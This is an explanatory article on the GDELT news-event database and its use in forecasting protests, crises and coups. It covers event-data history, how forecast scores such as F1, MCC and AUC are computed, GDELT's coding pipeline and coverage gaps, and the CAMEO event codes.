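# GDELT as a source for forecasting protests, political crises and coups

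## News-based event data and how forecasts are scored

The Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) is a free database of political events drawn from the world's news. Software scans news reports and writes a row for each event it finds, recording who did what to whom, where and when. The records go back to 1979, and new ones are added every 15 minutes, according to The GDELT Project's *Watching Our World Unfold*. Since the database's release in 2013, researchers have used it to forecast protests, domestic political crises, armed conflict and coups.

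Political scientists call records of this kind event data. For example, a newspaper of 5 March 2025 might have reported, "Teachers marched through Nairobi on Tuesday to demand higher pay from the government." An event record reduces this invented sentence to five entries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Teachers, Kenya |
| Action | Protest |
| Target | Government of Kenya |
| Place | Nairobi |
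| Date | 4 March 2025 |

The record omits the number of marchers and the pay claim. Older datasets kept even less. Schrodt and Gerner (2000), in *Analyzing International Event Data*, give the basic form as date, source, target and event, where "source" means the party that acts. Their real example is a Reuters report of 23 July 1990, ten days before Iraq invaded Kuwait, that Iraqi newspapers had denounced Kuwait's foreign minister as an American agent. The record is "900723 IRQ KUW 122", which gives the date, Iraq as the source, Kuwait as the target, and the code for "denounce".

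A single event record carries little information and may be wrong, so researchers mostly work with weekly or monthly totals. Schrodt and Gerner note that the invasion itself produced only one "military force" record. The crisis stands out in the data because so many governments and organisations then condemned the invasion, approved of it or commented on it.

Event data appeal to forecasters because they can show changes from week to week. Most quantitative research on conflict has relied on what Schrodt and Yonamine (2013), in *A Guide to Event Data*, call structural data, such as population, national income and type of government. These change slowly, and researchers usually have one figure a year. Structural data can help identify countries prone to unrest, but not the weeks when unrest is more likely.

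### From newspaper clippings to GDELT

The first event data came from people reading newspapers. Charles McClelland's World Event Interaction Survey (WEIS) covers 1966 to 1978, and Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB) covers 1948 to 1978 (Deng and Ning, 2021, *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning*). WEIS has 22 main categories of action, such as "consult", "warn" and "threaten", and 63 subcategories. COPDAB has 16 categories, which Azar ordered on a scale from conflict to cooperation. The WEIS coders worked from the *New York Times* and at various times included students in Santa Barbara and cadets at the US Naval Academy (Schrodt, 2023).

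With few exceptions, both schemes treated each country as a single actor. They recorded an attack by Pakistani rebels on Indian civilians as Pakistan attacking India. They would have recorded Kenya as both the source and the target of the Nairobi march, so data of this kind is a poor guide to domestic unrest.

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, sponsored much of the early work on event data in the hope of forecasting international crises. According to Schrodt and Gerner, this work had little lasting effect on foreign policy, partly because the researchers did not coordinate with the analysts who were supposed to use the results. Collection of new global event data stopped in the 1980s.

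Cheap computing and electronic news archives revived it. At the end of that decade Philip Schrodt, a political scientist then in Kansas, and his colleagues started the Kansas Event Data System (KEDS). Their program matched the words in the opening sentences of Reuters stories against dictionaries of political actors and verb phrases. Schrodt (2012) counts two practical automated systems in the 1990s, KEDS and the commercial VRA-Reader.

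Schrodt and Gerner at first considered machine coding a cheap and inferior substitute for human coding. After ten years they judged it superior, because a program applies the same rules every time. However, they had built the program themselves, and a program that applies its rules consistently can still repeat the same errors. Most projects train human coders until two of them agree on 80 to 90 per cent of reports, but Schrodt (2015), in *Event data in forecasting models*, doubts that agreement stays that high in long projects as coders leave and are replaced.

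By 2015 Schrodt thought the more important difference lay in what happens when many outlets report the same incident. A person reads ten reports of a car bombing and writes one record. A program codes each report separately. Suppose it codes any one report correctly 80 per cent of the time, and that its errors are independent. With one report, the chance of at least one correct record is 80 per cent and the expected number of wrong records is 0.2. With ten reports, a correct record is all but certain, but the program also produces two wrong ones on average, and with fifty reports it produces ten. Past a certain point, extra sources add mostly errors. (Independence is generous to the machine. Newspapers reprint wire stories, and a program that misreads the original will misread the copies.)

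GDELT took the many-source approach much further than KEDS had. According to the timeline in Schrodt's *GDELT* (2013), its creator, Kalev Leetaru, began downloading news stories in the autumn of 2011. In 2012 a successor to the KEDS program coded the whole collection using the newer CAMEO scheme (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which has separate codes for governments, armies, rebels and other groups within a country. Leetaru and Schrodt released the data in March 2013 and presented them at that year's meeting of the International Studies Association. Daily updates began in June.

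The first release held more than 200 million events. UCLA's *GDELT* page quotes the political scientist Jay Ulfelder's guess that GDELT would be the dataset "that launches a thousand dissertations". But at a workshop that September, Schrodt explained that Leetaru had set out to extract as many events as possible, and he warned of a "very high number of false positives", records of events that did not happen as coded.

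### The datasets researchers compare with GDELT

The dataset most similar to GDELT is ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, which Lockheed Martin and others developed for DARPA and the Office of Naval Research (Masad, *Getting Started with ICEWS in Python*). As with GDELT, software codes the events using CAMEO. ICEWS draws on about 200 news sources. For years, only the Defense Department and a few academics had access to the data. It was released to the public in 2015, and updates ended on 11 April 2023.

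Its successor is POLECAT (Political Event Classification, Attributes, and Types), which starts in 2018. Parus Analytics' *Automated Coding Papers* page describes a new coding program that uses neural networks and expert annotations instead of dictionaries, and a new coding scheme, PLOVER, that replaces CAMEO. The program processes news in seven languages. It is doubtful that POLECAT is still current. The *POLECAT Documentation* describes hourly updates and weekly posting, but the files that Peixoto turned into a public network dataset end in June 2024, and *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) uses data only to July 2024.

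The political scientist Clionadh Raleigh founded ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) in 2005 to track political violence and protest. Its trained researchers code events by hand from sources in more than 75 languages, and it publishes new data every week.

The Gold Standard Report is a hand-coded list of civil unrest events in Latin America. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, compiled it from newspapers as an independent evaluator so that others could score forecasts against it. It is more a scoring reference than an ongoing data service, and Deng and Ning list it as closed to the public.

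### What counts as a forecast

A forecasting model uses information available up to some date to give a yes-or-no answer or a probability for a later period. In Deng and Ning's notation, the model uses the last *k* periods of data for a place, up to time *t*, to forecast whether an event will occur there between *t* + Δ and *t* + Δ + δ. The lead time, Δ, is the time between *t* and the start of the forecast period, and δ determines how long that period lasts. With daily data, Δ = 3 and δ = 6, a forecast made on a Monday covers the seven days from Thursday to the following Wednesday.

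The width of the forecast window matters as much as the lead time. If a city has a 10 per cent chance of a protest on any day, and the days are independent, it has a 52 per cent chance of at least one protest in a week. The scores of daily and weekly forecasts for that city are therefore not comparable.

Researchers score a forecast against a list of events treated as what really happened, called the ground truth. The list may come from human coders, as in ACLED, or from the same machine-coded records used as the model's input. In the second case, the model is partly forecasting what the news will report and how software will code it.

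### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a model makes 1,000 protest forecasts, one per week for each of ten countries over 100 weeks. Protests occur in 100 of these country-weeks, so the base rate, the share of periods with an event, is 10 per cent.

| | Protest occurred | No protest occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: protest** | 60 hits | 90 false alarms |
| **Forecast: no protest** | 40 misses | 810 correct all-clears |

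*Accuracy* is the share of all forecasts that were right. The model got 870 out of 1,000 right, so its accuracy is 87 per cent. A rule that always answers "no" would be right in all 900 quiet country-weeks and wrong in the other 100. Its accuracy would be 90 per cent, higher than the model's, even though it never predicts an event.

*Precision* is the share of alarms that were right: 60 of 150, or 40 per cent. *Recall* is the share of events the model caught: 60 of 100, or 60 per cent. A cautious model can buy precision at the expense of recall, and a jumpy one the reverse, so researchers often report *F1*, which combines the two and sits closer to the lower:

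F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1.00 = 0.48

F1 ignores correct predictions that no event will occur, so it is misleading where events are common. If protests occur in 90 per cent of periods, a rule that always predicts a protest has a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 90 per cent and an F1 of 0.95.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of events correctly predicted and the share of quiet periods correctly predicted. The model correctly predicts 60 per cent of the protests and 90 per cent of the quiet country-weeks (810 of 900), so its balanced accuracy is 75 per cent. The rule that always predicts "no" is right for none of the protests and all of the quiet country-weeks, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss.

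The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) uses all four cells. It is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, with 1 for a perfect record, 0 for no relation and −1 for a forecaster who is always wrong:

MCC = (hits × all-clears − false alarms × misses) ÷ √(alarms × events × quiet periods × "no" forecasts)

For the model this is (60 × 810 − 90 × 40) ÷ √(150 × 100 × 900 × 850), or 0.42.

All of these measures need a yes-or-no forecast, but most models produce a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) avoids that choice. The curve plots recall against the share of quiet periods that set off a false alarm, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen period with an event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen quiet one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and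 perfect ranking gives 1. The table above gives only one point on the curve, at 60 per cent recall and 10 per cent false alarms. Joining that point to the curve's two endpoints with straight lines gives an area of 0.75, the same as the balanced accuracy.

AUC and balanced accuracy do not depend on the base rate, which makes studies easier to compare but misleads anyone who has to act on the alarms. If the model kept its 60 per cent recall and 10 per cent false alarm rate, but the event occurred in only 1 per cent of periods, as a coup might, then in 10,000 periods it would catch 60 of 100 events and raise 990 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would still be 75 per cent, but its precision would fall from 40 per cent to under 6 per cent.

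### Tomorrow will be like today

Always answering "no" is easy to beat on most of these measures. The persistence baseline is harder to beat. It forecasts that the next period will be like the latest known one, so it predicts a protest next week only if there was one this week. This works rather well because protests tend to come in runs. Suppose that 60 of the 100 protest weeks in the example followed another protest week in the same country. Persistence correctly predicts those 60 and misses the 40 that began a run. It also produces about 40 false alarms, because it predicts a protest for the week after each run ends.

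| Measure | Model | Always "no" | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Precision | 40% | undefined | 60% |
| Recall | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 50% | 78% |
| MCC | 0.42 | 0 (by convention) | 0.56 |

The model looked less respectable when compared with persistence, but persistence never forecasts the start of a run. All 40 of its misses are first weeks, when a warning would be most useful. A model that matched its overall score while catching some of those weeks would be worth having, but the overall score alone would not show that advantage. Persistence also tends to weaken as lead time grows, since a forecast for three weeks ahead can copy only the latest week known when the forecaster makes it.

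A model can also score well by learning which countries have frequent protests, without learning when the protests happen. Suppose two of the ten countries account for 90 of the 100 protest weeks. A forecaster who gives those two the same high probability every week, and the other eight the same low one, earns an AUC of 0.89. Models based on event data could plausibly be doing this. Schrodt reported in 2015 that attempts to find sequences of events that trigger a crisis had generally failed, and he leaned towards thinking such sequences were an illusion of hindsight. To the surprise of people in the field, event data did work well as a substitute for slow-changing structural indicators, since even noisy records show a clear difference between Somalia and Switzerland.

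## How GDELT turns news reports into event records

On 18 December 2007 the *New York Times* reported, "Iraqi leaders criticized Turkey on Monday for bombing Kurdish militants in northern Iraq". Schrodt used this report in his 2013 workshop to show how GDELT's software works. The sentence contains two events, the Iraqi criticism and the Turkish bombing, so it should produce two rows in the database. Before writing them, GDELT has to collect the article, match its words to codes for actors and actions, assign a place and a date, and check whether another outlet has already reported the same event.

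### The news that goes in

GDELT's original event files are divided into historical and daily files, which draw on different news. According to the GDELT Project's *Data Format Codebook V 1.03* (2013), the historical files cover January 1979 to March 2013, and the daily files begin on 1 April 2013.

The GDELT Project names twelve sources for the historical files, including Agence France Presse, United Press International, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and three Associated Press services. Schrodt gives a slightly different list, with Agence France Presse, the Associated Press and China's Xinhua from 1979, BBC Monitoring from 2000, and Google News from 2002, though he puts a question mark after the last date. Xinhua is not among the project's twelve. Both lists suggest that a few large agencies supplied most of the early news, and that the mix changed well before the live feed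 began.

Two of the twelve, BBC Monitoring and the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, gave GDELT access to news in other languages. The American service monitored foreign broadcasts and other outlets for nearly 70 years, "transcribing and translating selected content into English" (Leetaru, 2010, *The Scope of FBIS and BBC Open-Source Media Coverage, 1979–2008*). A protest that only a local-language newspaper covered is therefore probably missing from the historical files unless a monitor thought the report worth translating.

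The live feed is far broader. The GDELT Project now counts hundreds of thousands of broadcast, print and online sources in more than 100 languages. In February 2015 it added machine translation and announced that it was translating news in 65 languages, which made up 98.4 per cent of the non-English material it monitored each day. The software translates each article into English before coding it, so a translation error can become a coding error. For example, the Spanish word *manifestación* can mean a street demonstration or the expression of an opinion. If the software chooses the second meaning when the article means the first, GDELT does not record a protest.

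### Matching words to actors and actions

GDELT 1.0 coded events with TABARI (Textual Analysis By Augmented Replacement Instructions), the successor to KEDS. Other software first tidies up the names in an article so that TABARI can recognise them. TABARI then compares the text with about 15,000 verb phrases, each with an event code, and more than 30,000 noun phrases for actors. It is fast because it uses only shallow parsing, which finds the likely nouns and verbs without working out the full grammar of the sentence. Schrodt put its speed at around 5,000 events a second.

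In the Turkish example, "criticized" matches a phrase with the CAMEO code 111, for criticising or denouncing. "Iraqi" gives the country code IRQ and "leaders" adds GOV, for government, so the first actor is IRQGOV. "Turkey", coded TUR, is the target of the criticism but the actor for the second verb, "bombing". The target of the bombing, "Kurdish militants in northern Iraq", becomes IRQKRDREB, which combines the codes for Iraq, Kurds and rebels.

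A cruder program might have taken the first actor in the sentence as the source of both actions, and recorded the Iraqi government bombing Kurds. TABARI gets this sentence right, but Schrodt acknowledged that shallow parsing sometimes picked the wrong direct object and so the wrong source. (His slide gives the bombing the code 223, which lies outside CAMEO's 20 top-level categories. The CAMEO code for an attack from the air is 195.)

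The dictionaries limit what TABARI can find, because it recognises only the actors they list. If an article mentions "unidentified gunmen", GDELT may leave the country blank or omit the actor. GDELT also uses the dictionary's description of a group instead of the journalist's, so it records "radicalized terrorists" as insurgents if the dictionary lists the group that way. Most of the actor entries came from a list organised around states, and the verb phrases came from earlier projects that did not cover the whole world. Dictionary matching also cannot distinguish an "attack" that was a bombing from one that was a speech.

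Unlike KEDS, GDELT codes the whole story. Later in the *New York Times* report, the Kurdish leader Massoud Barzani condemns the attacks as a violation of Iraqi sovereignty. This could produce another record, possibly with no second actor, because GDELT does not require both a source and a target. Schrodt listed coding whole stories and accepting records with a missing actor among the causes of false records. But both practices also help with counting protests, since a report that thousands of people marched through Cairo may not name a target. The IsRootEvent field marks events from an article's lead paragraph, and the GDELT Project suggests using it as a rough guide to importance.

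### Choosing a place and a date

Separate software assigns locations, using a method from Leetaru (2012), *Fulltext Geocoding Versus Spatial Metadata for Large Text Archives*. The software finds every place name in the full text and tries to work out which place each name refers to, whereas archives had traditionally relied on editors to read each document and label it with a country. GDELT then links each of the two actors and the action to the place mentioned nearest to it in the text, so one record can have three locations. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the process also takes account of the verbs in surrounding sentences.

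An actor's location can differ from its nationality. If Russia's president visits Washington, GDELT records Russia as the actor's country code and Washington as the actor's location. The GDELT Project recommends using the location of the action to map events.

In the example, the place named nearest to the criticism in the text is Baghdad, which appears at the head of the report. The place named nearest to the bombing is "northern Iraq", which is neither a city nor a province. The software would probably record the location as Iraq and use the coordinates of the country's centre. That point is roughly 400 kilometres south of Dohuk, the province where the bombs fell, which the article names in its next sentence. Many GDELT records are placed at the centre of a country in this way. Researchers can use the location-type field to exclude them from city-level or province-level work.

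GDELT 2.0, the 2015 version, also estimates where each news outlet is based. A small rural radio station rarely names its country in its reports, so the station's location helps the software interpret the local place names.

Dates are just as easy to get wrong. The GDELT Project defines the date field as the day the event took place, but its codebook gives no rule for determining it. The Iraqi leaders spoke "on Monday", which was 17 December. The first sentence gives no date for the bombing, but the next places it on Sunday, 16 December. Software that used the publication date instead would record the bombing two days late. The rows below assume that GDELT got both dates right.

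| Field | Criticism | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 20071217 | 20071216 |
| Actor1Code | IRQGOV | TUR |
| EventCode | 111 | 195 |
| EventRootCode | 11 | 19 |
| QuadClass | 3 (verbal conflict) | 4 (material conflict) |
| Actor2Code | TUR | IRQKRDREB |
| ActionGeo_Type | 4 (city outside the US) | 1 (country) |
| ActionGeo_Fullname | Baghdad, Baghdad, Iraq | Iraq |
| NumSources | 1 | 1 |
| NumArticles | 1 | 1 |

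A full row in the historical files has 57 fields. Most of the others break the actor codes into parts, repeat the date in other formats or describe the three locations.

### Merging repeated reports

Many outlets will report the same bombing, and GDELT tries to keep one row for it. The software compares the coded fields, not the wording of the articles. When it finds a match, it raises three counts in the existing row: NumMentions (all references to the event, including repeats within an article), NumArticles (the articles that contain them) and NumSources (the outlets). The codebook does not list which fields must match, but any such rule fails when journalists describe one event in different ways. The reports below are invented, and the results assume that actors, action, place and date must all match.

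| Report | Coded as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Turkey bombed Kurdish militants in northern Iraq on Sunday" | TUR, 195, IRQKRDREB, Iraq, 16 December | First row |
| The same sentence in a second newspaper | Same codes | Merged, with NumSources now 2 |
| "Turkish warplanes bombed Kurdish militants in Dohuk on Sunday" | TURMIL, 195, IRQKRDREB, Dohuk, 16 December | New row |
| "Turkey bombed Kurdish militants in northern Iraq", printed on 18 December with no day given | TUR, 195, IRQKRDREB, Iraq, 18 December | New row |

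GDELT can record one raid as three rows. If two unrelated groups of students march in Cairo on the same day, however, their records may be identical and GDELT may merge them. The number of rows is therefore a count of distinct descriptions, which rises with both the number of events and the variety of the coverage. Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, cites an assessment that put redundancy in the event table at around 20 per cent.

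The mention counts can also give a forecasting model information from the future. The GDELT Project explains that NumMentions keeps rising when later articles refer back to an event, for instance on the anniversary of a bombing. In 2013 the daily files gave only the first count. But the project had coded the historical files all at once, so a record from 2004 may include mentions from 2005 or later. A model that uses these counts to forecast events in early 2005 may therefore be using information that nobody had at the time.

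New articles can also add old events to the database. The DATEADDED field gives the day a record entered the database. In the live feed, a researcher can use this field to exclude records added after the forecast date.

### GDELT 1.0 and GDELT 2.0

In September 2013 Schrodt was still planning GDELT's second version. He wanted to replace TABARI with PETRARCH, a new program that would use a full grammatical parse of each sentence to distinguish "demonstrators protested" from "marchers carried protest signs" and to identify actors missing from the dictionaries. In early 2014 a dispute over GDELT's news sources divided the people behind it, and Schrodt left the project.

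Outsiders can do little to check the older sources, because GDELT distributes event records without the articles behind them and the historical files do not include web addresses. The daily files give one address per event, however many articles reported it.

GDELT 2.0 began on 19 February 2015. Its announcement describes translation, faster updates and new kinds of data, but does not mention PETRARCH or any other new event coder.

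| | GDELT 1.0 | GDELT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the event data | 1979 | 19 February 2015, at launch |
| Updates | Daily | Every 15 minutes |
| Fields per event | 57, or 58 from April 2013 | 61 |
| Machine translation | None announced | 65 languages |
| Articles listed per event | None, or one from April 2013 | All, in a separate table |

The three extra fields give a smaller administrative district, such as a US county, for each of a record's three locations. At launch, anyone who needed a long series had to join the two versions. The project promised to release the data back to 1979 in the new format later that spring.

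A separate table, Mentions, has a row for each mention of an event, with the time the article appeared. Researchers can use it to trace a story from the outlet that first reported it to those that picked it up later. They can also count an event's mentions up to a given hour, which avoids the problem with NumMentions.

The Global Knowledge Graph (GKG) describes articles instead of events. According to Britain's statistics office, the ONS, each entry breaks one article down into its locations, people, organisations, themes, numbers, pictures and sentiments. A report on bread prices in Cairo might produce no event record, because it doesn't describe one party acting on another, but it would have a GKG entry with themes such as food prices. That could be useful for forecasting protests. The GDELT Project's *Introducing GKG 2.0* announced the GKG's move in 2015 from an experimental release to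 a production version with a fixed format. The 2015 version also uses 24 software packages to score each article on more than 2,300 emotions and themes.

### How much of the world's news does GDELT see?

El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, tested how complete GDELT's coverage is by comparing it with Common Crawl News, a news stream that the non-profit web archive Common Crawl has published since 2016. For the first six months of 2023, GDELT had 96.4 million articles from 63,325 web domains, while Common Crawl News had 103.9 million articles from 27,032 domains.

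Only 4,626 domains appeared in both collections, or 5.4 per cent of the combined total. GDELT covered 17 per cent of the domains in the smaller list. If both were close to complete, they would overlap far more.

The true overlap may be larger than 5.4 per cent, though. Several of Common Crawl's most frequent domains begin with "www.", while none of GDELT's top ten do, and El Ouadi and Beskow do not mention removing the prefix before comparing the lists. If they left it in, they counted some newspapers as two different sources. They also write that 46 per cent of the GDELT dataset comes from domains with ten or fewer articles, which must be a mistake. Ten articles from each of the 63,325 domains would come to 633,250, less than 1 per cent of the total. The 46 per cent is presumably the share of domains, not articles.

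GDELT's largest source was a Chinese site, shuju.aweb.com.cn, with 996,647 pages in six months, or about 5,500 a day. *Shuju* is Chinese for "data", and pages published at that rate are more likely to be automatic listings than journalism. MSN and Yahoo News, which republish other outlets' stories, were also in the top ten. One agency report can therefore reach GDELT through several "sources", so a high NumSources is weak evidence that several journalists independently confirmed an event. Common Crawl has similar problems, with more than 92,000 pages from Nike's website. English was the most common language in both collections, at 36 per cent of GDELT's articles and 44 per cent of Common Crawl's.

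### The missing weeks of June 2025

GDELT's collection system failed in June 2025. Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*, found 1,665 consecutive 15-minute files missing from the GKG, from 18:00 UTC on 14 June to 02:00 on 2 July. He presumes that the failure followed a worldwide Google Cloud outage on 12 June, but GDELT has not documented the cause. The gap covers most of that month's war between Israel and Iran. Klimin counted only GKG files, but the event table relies on the same collection of news, so it presumably has the same gap.

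Klimin tried to fill the gap using web archives. He estimated from the surrounding weeks how many articles GDELT would normally have processed, then searched Common Crawl and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for articles from the same outlets. This produced 281,620 records, with at least one for every missing file, but reached only about 14 per cent of the expected volume. The outlets in the reconstruction would have supplied about 84 per cent of the expected articles.

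GDELT's software is not public, so Klimin also had to write his own program to turn the articles into GKG records. He compared its output with GDELT's on 193,550 English articles from 2020 to 2025. Some web pages had changed since GDELT processed them, so he also separately compared the results for 54,485 articles whose title matched and whose length was within 10 per cent of the original. As a further test, he reconstructed the week of 2–8 June 2025, for which GDELT's own records survive, and was able to compare 5,918 of the recovered articles with their GDELT records.

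| Agreement with GDELT's records | All English articles | Same title, similar length | Week of 2–8 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (average error, in points) | 1.79 | 1.47 | 1.69 |
| People (F1) | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Organisations (F1) | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Locations (F1) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The tone of GDELT's articles had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so an average error of 1.79 points is nearly half the usual variation between articles. Tone is therefore usable as an average over many articles but poor for single ones. The error was larger, at 2.1 to 2.6 points, for articles translated from five other languages. Complete counts, such as the number of people killed together with where it happened, had an F1 of only 0.07. These scores measure agreement with GDELT rather than accuracy, since GDELT's own entries may be wrong. They may also slightly overstate agreement,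 because Klimin had adjusted his tone vocabulary to fit other GDELT scores and built his list of places from GDELT's records.

The recovered articles also differ as a group from those GDELT would have collected. After Klimin adjusted for the mix of outlets, their average tone was about 0.3 points less negative than in the weeks on either side. Their mix of themes differed from those weeks nearly four times as much as those weeks differed from each other. He advises against using the reconstruction for complete counts of articles or events, which most protest models require. It may still help researchers who use the GKG's themes or tone, but it offers no replacement for the event records.

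### What gaps and new sources do to a model

Suppose that a country has a steady 40 protest records a week, that the event table lost everything in the missing period, and that a model uses the average of the last four weeks. If the researcher's software treats missing files as zeros, the model receives these numbers:

| Week beginning | Protest records | Four-week average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | 40 | 40 |
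| 9 June | 33 | 38 |
| 16 June | 0 | 28 |
| 23 June | 0 | 18 |
| 30 June | 28 | 15 |
| 7 July | 40 | 17 |
| 14 July | 40 | 27 |

The model's input shows unrest collapsing and then surging, although nothing changed in the country. The average is lowest after the feed has started to recover, so the distortion continues after the gap ends. The effect on the score depends on the ground truth. If the researcher also takes that from GDELT, the two empty weeks count as peaceful and a forecast of calm is scored as correct. If it comes from ACLED, the protests are still recorded, and the model misses them because of the gap in its input rather than any flaw in the model. The safest course is to mark the affected weeks as missing and exclude them from both training and scoring, along with any forecast whose input includes them. For analyses that use the reconstructed GKG records, Klimin recommends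 adding a variable that marks which records are original.

New sources are harder to deal with because they leave no gap in the data. Schrodt warned that the arrival of Google News in about 2002 raised the variance of the series as well as its level. Researchers often correct for growing volume by dividing protest records by all records, but this works only if the new outlets report the same mix of events as the old ones. For example, a country might have 1,000 records a month, of which 50 are protests. If GDELT then adds local-language newspapers that contribute another 1,000 records, including 100 protests that the international agencies had ignored, the protest share rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent even though the number of actual protests hasn't changed.

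The introduction of machine translation in 2015 could have had this effect, especially in countries with little English-language news. A model trained on earlier years and tested on later ones would then raise too many alarms in those countries. Shuffling the years together before dividing them into training and test data would hide the problem, since the model would be trained on examples from both periods. Its score would be higher, but it wouldn't show the researcher how well the model would perform after the next change of sources.

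## The event categories and the scores attached to each record

To count protests in GDELT, researchers first have to decide which event codes to include. The codes come from CAMEO, which Schrodt's group in Kansas developed for its research on third-party mediation, according to Parus Analytics' *CAMEO Event Data Codebook*. *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) defines each code and gives examples from news reports. GDELT uses a later version, from March 2012.

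### The 20 root codes

CAMEO codes have two, three or four digits, and each extra digit narrows the description. Code 14 is protest, 145 is violent protest, and 1452 is violent protest for a change of policy. GDELT stores the full code in the EventCode field and the two-digit root code in EventRootCode, so researchers can count events at either level.

The table lists the root codes' scores on the Goldstein scale, which runs from −10 for the most hostile events to +10 for the most cooperative. The scores come from Schrodt's *CAMEO Scale* (2007).

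| Code | Event type | Score | Code | Event type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Make public statement | 0.0 | 11 | Disapprove | −2.0 |
| 02 | Appeal | 3.0 | 12 | Reject | −4.0 |
| 03 | Express intent to cooperate | 4.0 | 13 | Threaten | −6.0 |
| 04 | Consult | 1.0 | 14 | Protest | −6.5 |
| 05 | Engage in diplomatic cooperation | 3.5 | 15 | Exhibit force posture | −7.2 |
| 06 | Engage in material cooperation | 6.0 | 16 | Reduce relations | −4.0 |
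| 07 | Provide aid | 7.0 | 17 | Coerce | −7.0 |
| 08 | Yield | 5.0 | 18 | Assault | −9.0 |
| 09 | Investigate | −2.0 | 19 | Fight | −10.0 |
| 10 | Demand | −5.0 | 20 | Use unconventional mass violence | −10.0 |

Software must read the codes as text, because reading them as numbers drops the leading zeros. The documentation of *cameo_codes*, a code dictionary for ICEWS users, gives the example of 010 (make a statement) becoming 10 (demand). The same mistake turns 014 (consider policy option) into 14 (protest), so a researcher who selects every code beginning with 14 will count governments considering a policy as protests.

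### What counts as a protest

Code 14 has six main subtypes.

| Code | Form of protest | Example from Schrodt and Yilmaz |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | Political dissent of no other listed kind | Lithuanian conservatives collect signatures for a ban on same-sex marriage |
| 141 | Demonstration or rally | Ethnic Albanians demonstrate in Kosovo |
| 142 | Hunger strike | Ethnic Turks refuse food over their deportation from Sweden |
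| 143 | Strike or boycott | Palestinians in the West Bank stay away from work |
| 144 | Obstruction of roads or buildings | French paper workers block a bridge over the Rhine with sawdust |
| 145 | Violent protest or riot | Prisoners in Israel set fire to their mattresses |

Every protest code except 140 can take a fourth digit for the protesters' demand: 1 for a change of leadership, 2 for a change of policy, 3 for rights and 4 for a change of institutions or regime. Calls for new elections belong under 1 and calls for independence under 4. The fourth digit applies only when the report makes the demand clear.

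Root code 14 is therefore much broader than street protest. It covers a petition, one politician's hunger strike and a party's boycott of an election. Schrodt and Yilmaz use 1441, obstruction to demand a change of leadership, for rebels in Ivory Coast who blocked transport into Abidjan while trying to overthrow the president. For forecasting street demonstrations, 141 is a better starting point than all of 14, perhaps with 144 and 145 added.

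Some events that a reader might expect under 14 belong in other categories. A rally in support of a government probably goes under 05, and a vigil under 017. When Egyptian police opened fire to disperse demonstrators, the event counted as a "fight" with small arms, code 193. Announced protests count as "threats", because CAMEO treats any hostile act reported in the future tense as a threat. French farmers' announcement on a Friday that they would blockade Paris from Monday night belongs under 133, "threaten political dissent". That code could be one of the more useful inputs to a protest forecast, since it can give several days' notice.

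### Who acted

CAMEO builds actor codes from three-letter blocks, usually a country followed by a role. Schrodt, Yilmaz and colleagues (2008) explain in *Coding Sub-State Actors using the CAMEO Actor Coding Framework* that roles are needed because almost all contemporary conflicts involve groups other than states. The 2007 codebook ranks the role codes by priority.

| Priority | Role codes |
|---|---|
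| First | GOV (government), MIL (military), COP (police), JUD (courts), SPY (intelligence services), OPP (political opposition), REB (armed rebels) |
| Second | BUS (business), CVL (civilians), EDU (teachers and students), ELI (former officials and celebrities), LAB (workers and unions), LEG (legislature), MED (media), REF (refugees) |
| Last resort | MOD ("moderates"), RAD ("radicals"), UAF (unidentified armed forces) |

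The order affects how protests are coded. A trade union is LAB only if it doesn't qualify as OPP, so marches by two similar unions can be recorded under different roles. A researcher who selects only the opposition's protests will miss some of these marches.

Roles can also change. The dictionaries list Israel's Labor Party as part of the government in some periods and as opposition in all others, with the dates written into its entry. If nobody updates an entry after an election, the new ministers are still coded as opposition. The country block can also mislead, because LBNREB means rebels based in Lebanon, who are not necessarily fighting the Lebanese government.

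### QuadClass and "material conflict"

GDELT also puts every event into one of four classes, in a field called QuadClass: 1 for verbal cooperation, 2 for material cooperation, 3 for verbal conflict and 4 for material conflict. The GDELT Project's 2013 codebook does not list the root codes in each class. A common arrangement puts 01–05 in class 1, 06–08 in class 2, 09–13 in class 3 and 14–20 in class 4. In GDELT's own files, protests are in class 4.

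*Combining Heterogeneous Data Sources for Civil Unrest Forecasting* (Korkmaz, Cadena and colleagues, 2015) groups the root codes differently, giving each class five consecutive codes. This puts investigations and demands (09 and 10) under material cooperation, and protests and shows of force (14 and 15) under verbal conflict. The grouping is hard to defend, since a demand scores −5 on the Goldstein scale and a riot is plainly not just verbal. It didn't harm the forecasts, because the model used the 20 root codes separately.

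A count of material conflict depends heavily on whether it includes protests and shows of force. Suppose a country has 300 protest records in a month, 40 shows of force and 340 records under codes 16–20. The common arrangement includes all three groups and gives 680 records of material conflict, while the five-code arrangement includes only codes 16–20 and gives 340. If protests double the next month and nothing else changes, the first count rises to 980 and the second stays at 340. If a paper reports "material conflict" without listing its codes, readers can't tell whether protests are in the count. If they are, a model that forecasts protests from material conflict is partly forecasting them from earlier protests. Each row of GDELT has both the root code and the class, so a researcher can check the grouping by cross-tabulating the two.

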